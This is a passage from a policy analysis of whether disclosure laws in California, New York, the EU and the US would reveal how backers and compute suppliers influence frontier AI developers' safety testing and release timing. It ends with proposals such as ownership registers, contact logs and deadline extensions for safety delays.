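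The small number of companies is also a problem. Nini and colleagues had 4,412 breaches to study, whereas only three leading American developers depend heavily on outside backers. Suppose the three together launch 18 major models a year, and testing takes eight weeks on average, typically varying by four weeks either way. If half of the launches fell close to a funding deadline and the deadline shortened testing by one week, a researcher would need about 500 launches, or 28 years of data, to have a good chance of detecting the effect. A two-week effect would need about 125 launches, or seven years. These launch and testing figures are invented. A real researcher would first need the dates on which testing began and the funding deadlines, and Anthropic blacked out the details of its revenue targets.

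The closest equivalents for AI are the FTC's and CMA's reviews of a few partnerships and the evidence from Musk's lawsuit. These are case studies with no comparison group, so for now investigators have to work as a court would, by asking for the messages and for evidence of what people planned to do before the backer contacted them.

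## What AI developers must disclose, and what these rules would add

Investigators need to know who the backers are before they can ask for a backer's messages. AI laws rarely help them find out, because legislators have focused on the models. The main exception is a New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. The law does not require developers to name their owners, investors or computing suppliers.

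Two of its provisions could still expose a backer's pressure indirectly. One requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If the framework promises eight weeks of testing and the developer stops after five to meet a funding target, it breaks the law whatever the reason. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the invented example of a $30 billion funding promise, six weeks of extra testing cost the developer $6 billion in expected funding, 6,000 times the maximum fine.

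The law also bars contracts that stop certain employees from warning the authorities about a serious danger, so a confidentiality clause in a cloud agreement could not silence them. It protects only employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so finance staff who know the funding terms would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking.

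New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But New York also requires large developers to report their owners. The rule is in section 1428, the text of which is in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026):

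- A developer that is privately held, or whose ultimate parent is, must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it. It must also list anyone who did so in the past five years.
- If the developer or its ultimate parent trades on the stock market, it must list only owners of 50% or more.
- Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.
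- The penalty for not filing, or for not correcting false information, is $1,000 a day.

Of the five main American developers, only OpenAI is still private, so it will have to name Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation and any other 5% owner. If it lists its shares in the first half of 2027, as it expects to, the 50% threshold will apply to it too.

Anthropic went public six weeks before the law takes effect. If it had stayed private, it would have had to report Amazon and Google, and probably FTX, which held about 8% until 2024. Now it would have to report at most the founders' company, which has 50.1% of the general votes but no economic interest. The law does not specify whether votes alone count as an "interest" in a developer.

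The higher threshold for listed companies makes sense if legislators assumed that securities filings already identify large shareholders. But the securities rules on large holdings don't cover non-voting stock, so neither set of rules requires Anthropic to name Amazon as an owner.

Section 1428 has other gaps. It does not define beneficial ownership, so the state will have to decide whether to count investors who can neither vote nor sell the shares. It does not mention suppliers. A developer that has raised billions but has little revenue does not have to file, although financial contracting theory suggests that companies short of cash are the most exposed to influence from their backers.

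The public may not see the owners' names either. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the law does not specify whether the list will include their owners. The law exempts incident reports and certain risk assessments from New York's public-records law but does not mention ownership statements. A journalist could therefore request those statements, though the state might withhold information that it considers a trade secret.

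The new office that will receive the statements hired its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It has since opened registration, and the state's attorney general has set up a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

### The European Union and the US government

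The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and give the documents to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documents must include the amount of computing and energy used in training, but need not include who paid for the computing or supplied it.

The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter comes closer to covering outside influence than either American state law does. Signatories must describe whether input from outside parties, a term broad enough to include investors, affects their decisions to go ahead with a model, and through what process. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

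The description goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. The description covers a company's standing procedures, so a developer could truthfully say that no investor has a role in its release decisions, even if an investor's executive had called about a launch the week before.

The US government has no comparable rule for developers. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials also ask developers about their backers. Testing a model would not reveal who its developer's backers are.

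At the federal level, a developer mostly discloses its backers by going public. A listed company must describe the main risks to its business, attach its most important contracts and report every quarter. Anthropic's listing adds a little less than usual because its founders' votes make it a "controlled company", which Nasdaq exempts from some rules on independent directors. These disclosure rules don't apply to private developers, so outsiders have to rely on the filings of whichever backers are listed themselves.

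### Amazon's position in Anthropic

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is a good test of the older rules because the 2026 listing revealed much of what they might have uncovered. At the end of 2025, the public knew that Amazon had invested at least $8 billion, that it had a right to be consulted, and that Anthropic used Amazon's cloud. The public did not know Amazon's percentage stake or the terms of its notes. The conclusions below are inferences from the wording of the rules, since no regulator has applied most of them to this relationship.

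Securities law did not require Anthropic to disclose anything while it was private. Amazon had to report its own results, and Lichtenberg notes that it gained $62.9 billion on its holdings in private companies, chiefly Anthropic, between January and September 2026. Amazon's shareholders could see that the stake was valuable, but not what it allowed Amazon to do.

If Anthropic had listed a few years earlier, it would probably have had to publish Amazon's convertible notes, including the 12% cap on conversion. It would not have had to report Amazon as a large shareholder or as an insider, because Amazon's stock has no vote. Anthropic filed to list on 26 October but did not disclose fuller terms until 17 November, two days before trading began at a listing price of $83. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that the notes convert at about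 $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year Amazon bought them.

The Federal Reserve's test for control of a bank is the strictest of the finance rules, but Amazon would probably not have been presumed to have control even under that test. The Fed limits an investor's business with a bank only once the investor has 5% of the votes, and it exempts some stock that gains votes only when sold to others. Amazon's share of the total equity would be under a third even if it converted every note. The Fed could still have reviewed the relationship as a whole and found a controlling influence. It would have read the cloud contract during that review, but the contract would not have become public.

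Amazon would not have appeared on a defence contractor's form, because it is American. If the investor had been a foreign company with the same terms, the contractor would have had to report the non-voting stock, the notes, the cloud contract and probably the income from marketplace sales. Defence officials could then have insisted on changes to the loan terms before granting a clearance. Even so, the form would have recorded only the investor's power to influence decisions, not what it had said to managers.

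Medicine's rules would have produced several partial disclosures:

- A public database like Open Payments would have given the date and amount of each Amazon payment, and perhaps the value of any free computing. It would have omitted the conditions attached to the money and Anthropic's promise to spend billions on Amazon's cloud.
- A rule like the FDA's would have told a regulator about the financial interests of the people who tested Claude. Many of Anthropic's own safety staff probably hold its shares, so the regulator would have learned more about them than about Amazon.
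- A declaration like those in medical journals would have required Anthropic to state publicly whether Amazon helped to design a safety test, interpret the results or decide to publish them. It would not have covered Amazon's views on the launch date.
- A registry like the one for clinical trials would have recorded the planned length of a test, so anyone could have noticed if Anthropic cut it short. The reason would have remained unknown.

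The hypothetical state fund, which holds 6% of a developer through three vehicles but can direct only 1.5% of the votes, would be harder to detect than Amazon. A supplier that owns no shares is also harder to detect. One example is SpaceX, which rents computing to Anthropic and is not among its known investors.

| Rule | State fund behind three vehicles | SpaceX as a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Securities rules, if the developer is listed | Nothing | The contract, if the developer judges that its business substantially depends on it |
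| New York's ownership statement, if the developer is private | Nothing if New York counts only shares the fund can vote or sell; its name if New York counts its full economic interest | Nothing |
| The defence form | Its name, if the developer can find out who is behind the vehicles | Nothing, because SpaceX is American |
| A payments database like Open Payments | Payments under the vehicles' names | Free or discounted computing, but not computing sold at the market price |
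| A declaration like a journal author's | Its name, if the developer knows it | Any part it played in the safety tests |

The state fund falls outside New York's rule because none of its vehicles reaches 5%. The developer also may not know who is behind them, and a law that punishes only the developer gives the fund's managers little reason to help.

Only securities rules make a developer's suppliers public, and those rules depend on the developer's view of which contracts matter. Anthropic's cloud contracts are missing from Rijo's list of its October exhibits. SpaceX's right to take back computing from Anthropic on 90 days' notice became public because both companies were selling shares in the same year. A private developer renting from a private data-centre company would not have had to reveal such a right to anyone.

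### Proposals

New York already has the beginnings of a register of owners. Its AI office could probably extend it without new legislation. Section 1428 lets the office prescribe what the statement contains, and the RAISE Act also lets it consider additional reporting requirements. The office could define beneficial ownership to include non-voting stock, convertible notes and money invested through vehicles. Removing the 50% threshold for listed companies would require an amendment. A developer might argue in court that a section about ownership does not let the office demand supplier contracts.

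Heim and colleagues' plan for cloud oversight would create part of a compute register, because it would require providers to record who uses how much computing. These records would show how much a developer depends on each provider, but not the contract terms, such as a notice period or a minimum payment.

A pending bill gives New York another reason to want those terms. State senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 in October 2026. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026), it would let the AI office limit the computing that a developer uses for training when this is necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Unless Anthropic's fixed compute commitments excuse it from paying when a regulator intervenes, a limit would leave it paying Google and Amazon for idle machines. An official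 considering a limit ought to know beforehand whether the commitments include such an exception.

The bill would also cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they have no products. The new reports that StateScoop describes cover automated research and changes in risk, but not owners or suppliers. State-licensed independent examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators now depend largely on what companies volunteer and on employees who speak up, sometimes harming their careers. An examiner who can ask why a test ended early might learn about a funding deadline that an ownership statement would not show.

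Confidential filing would let a regulator see the unredacted contracts. The defence form would be a useful model if its questions about foreign persons were extended to any large backer. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sending confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. States could use the same platform to share funding and supply contracts with each other.

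A log of backers' contacts with developers would go further than any current AI law. The US Federal Communications Commission already generally requires lobbyists to file a summary within two business days of discussing a pending rule with its officials. A developer could likewise record each time a backer commented on a model's testing or release, with the date, the people involved and what the backer wanted. Such a log would preserve remarks like Microsoft's message to Sam Altman that "sooner is best" for charging for ChatGPT. But it would miss influence that involves no contact, such as when a finance chief reads a funding clause and argues for an early launch.

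Recusal rules would keep people with a financial tie to a backer out of safety decisions. They could have covered Antonio Gracias, who is a SpaceX director and runs a firm that finances its chips, and Yasmin Razavi, the venture investor who sat on Anthropic's board before the listing. They would not affect Amazon, which has no director at Anthropic. A developer also could not exclude everyone who owns its shares, since that would probably rule out most of its safety team. OpenAI's agreement with California instead requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions.

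The most direct remedy is to ban contract terms that penalise a developer for delaying a launch for safety reasons. California's ban on contracts that silence safety staff shows that a legislature can regulate such private agreements. Banning only payments tied to a launch date would not be enough, because a revenue target has much the same effect. The law could instead extend any contract deadline by the length of the safety delay. If a revenue target fell due on 31 December and the developer postponed a model by six weeks for further testing, the new deadline would be 11 February.

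Developers would then have reason to describe ordinary delays as safety delays, so an independent party would have to confirm them. The state-licensed examiners in the New York bill could do this. Investors might also offer less money in return. An extension would not relieve developers of fixed compute commitments, because the supplier has already built the data centre and somebody has to pay for it.

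### Trade secrets, security, cost and moral licence

Companies will object that their contracts contain trade secrets. Prices and chip volumes probably deserve protection, since a rival could use them in its own negotiations. But a competitor seems unlikely to gain much from knowing that a payment depends on reaching a revenue target by a certain date. California and New York already allow developers to black out trade secrets in their safety documents, but developers must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A legislature could apply the same rule to funding terms. Requiring companies to publish only the terms that bear on safety would keep most of their other terms confidential.

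Security is a better objection to a public register of compute contracts. A list of which data centres train which models would help spies and saboteurs choose targets. Confidential filing reduces this risk but puts the information in one place. A state office that hired its first full-time employee in September may not be ready to guard it. The office could lower the risk by collecting contract terms without data centre locations.

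The cost of filing is a weak objection, because the rules would apply to only a few very large companies. New York already charges developers for the cost of its AI office. Tracing the investors behind every fund would cost more, and some investors might prefer to put their money elsewhere. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor's announcement, describes "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists" to the original RAISE Act. That is a politician's account of defeated opponents, but it suggests that investors would fight a broader register.

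People who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel freer to act on it, an effect called moral licence, as advisers did in the coin-jar experiment. A developer that published its backers' names might likewise think it had dealt with the problem. The related experiments suggest that disclosure works better when the person receiving it can impose a penalty, or when the adviser can refuse the conflict. These findings favour telling a regulator that can question a release over telling the public alone. They also favour disclosing a proposed funding clause before the developer signs it, while the parties can still remove it. Nobody has tested either arrangement on AI developers, and a company's board may not behave like volunteers in an experiment.
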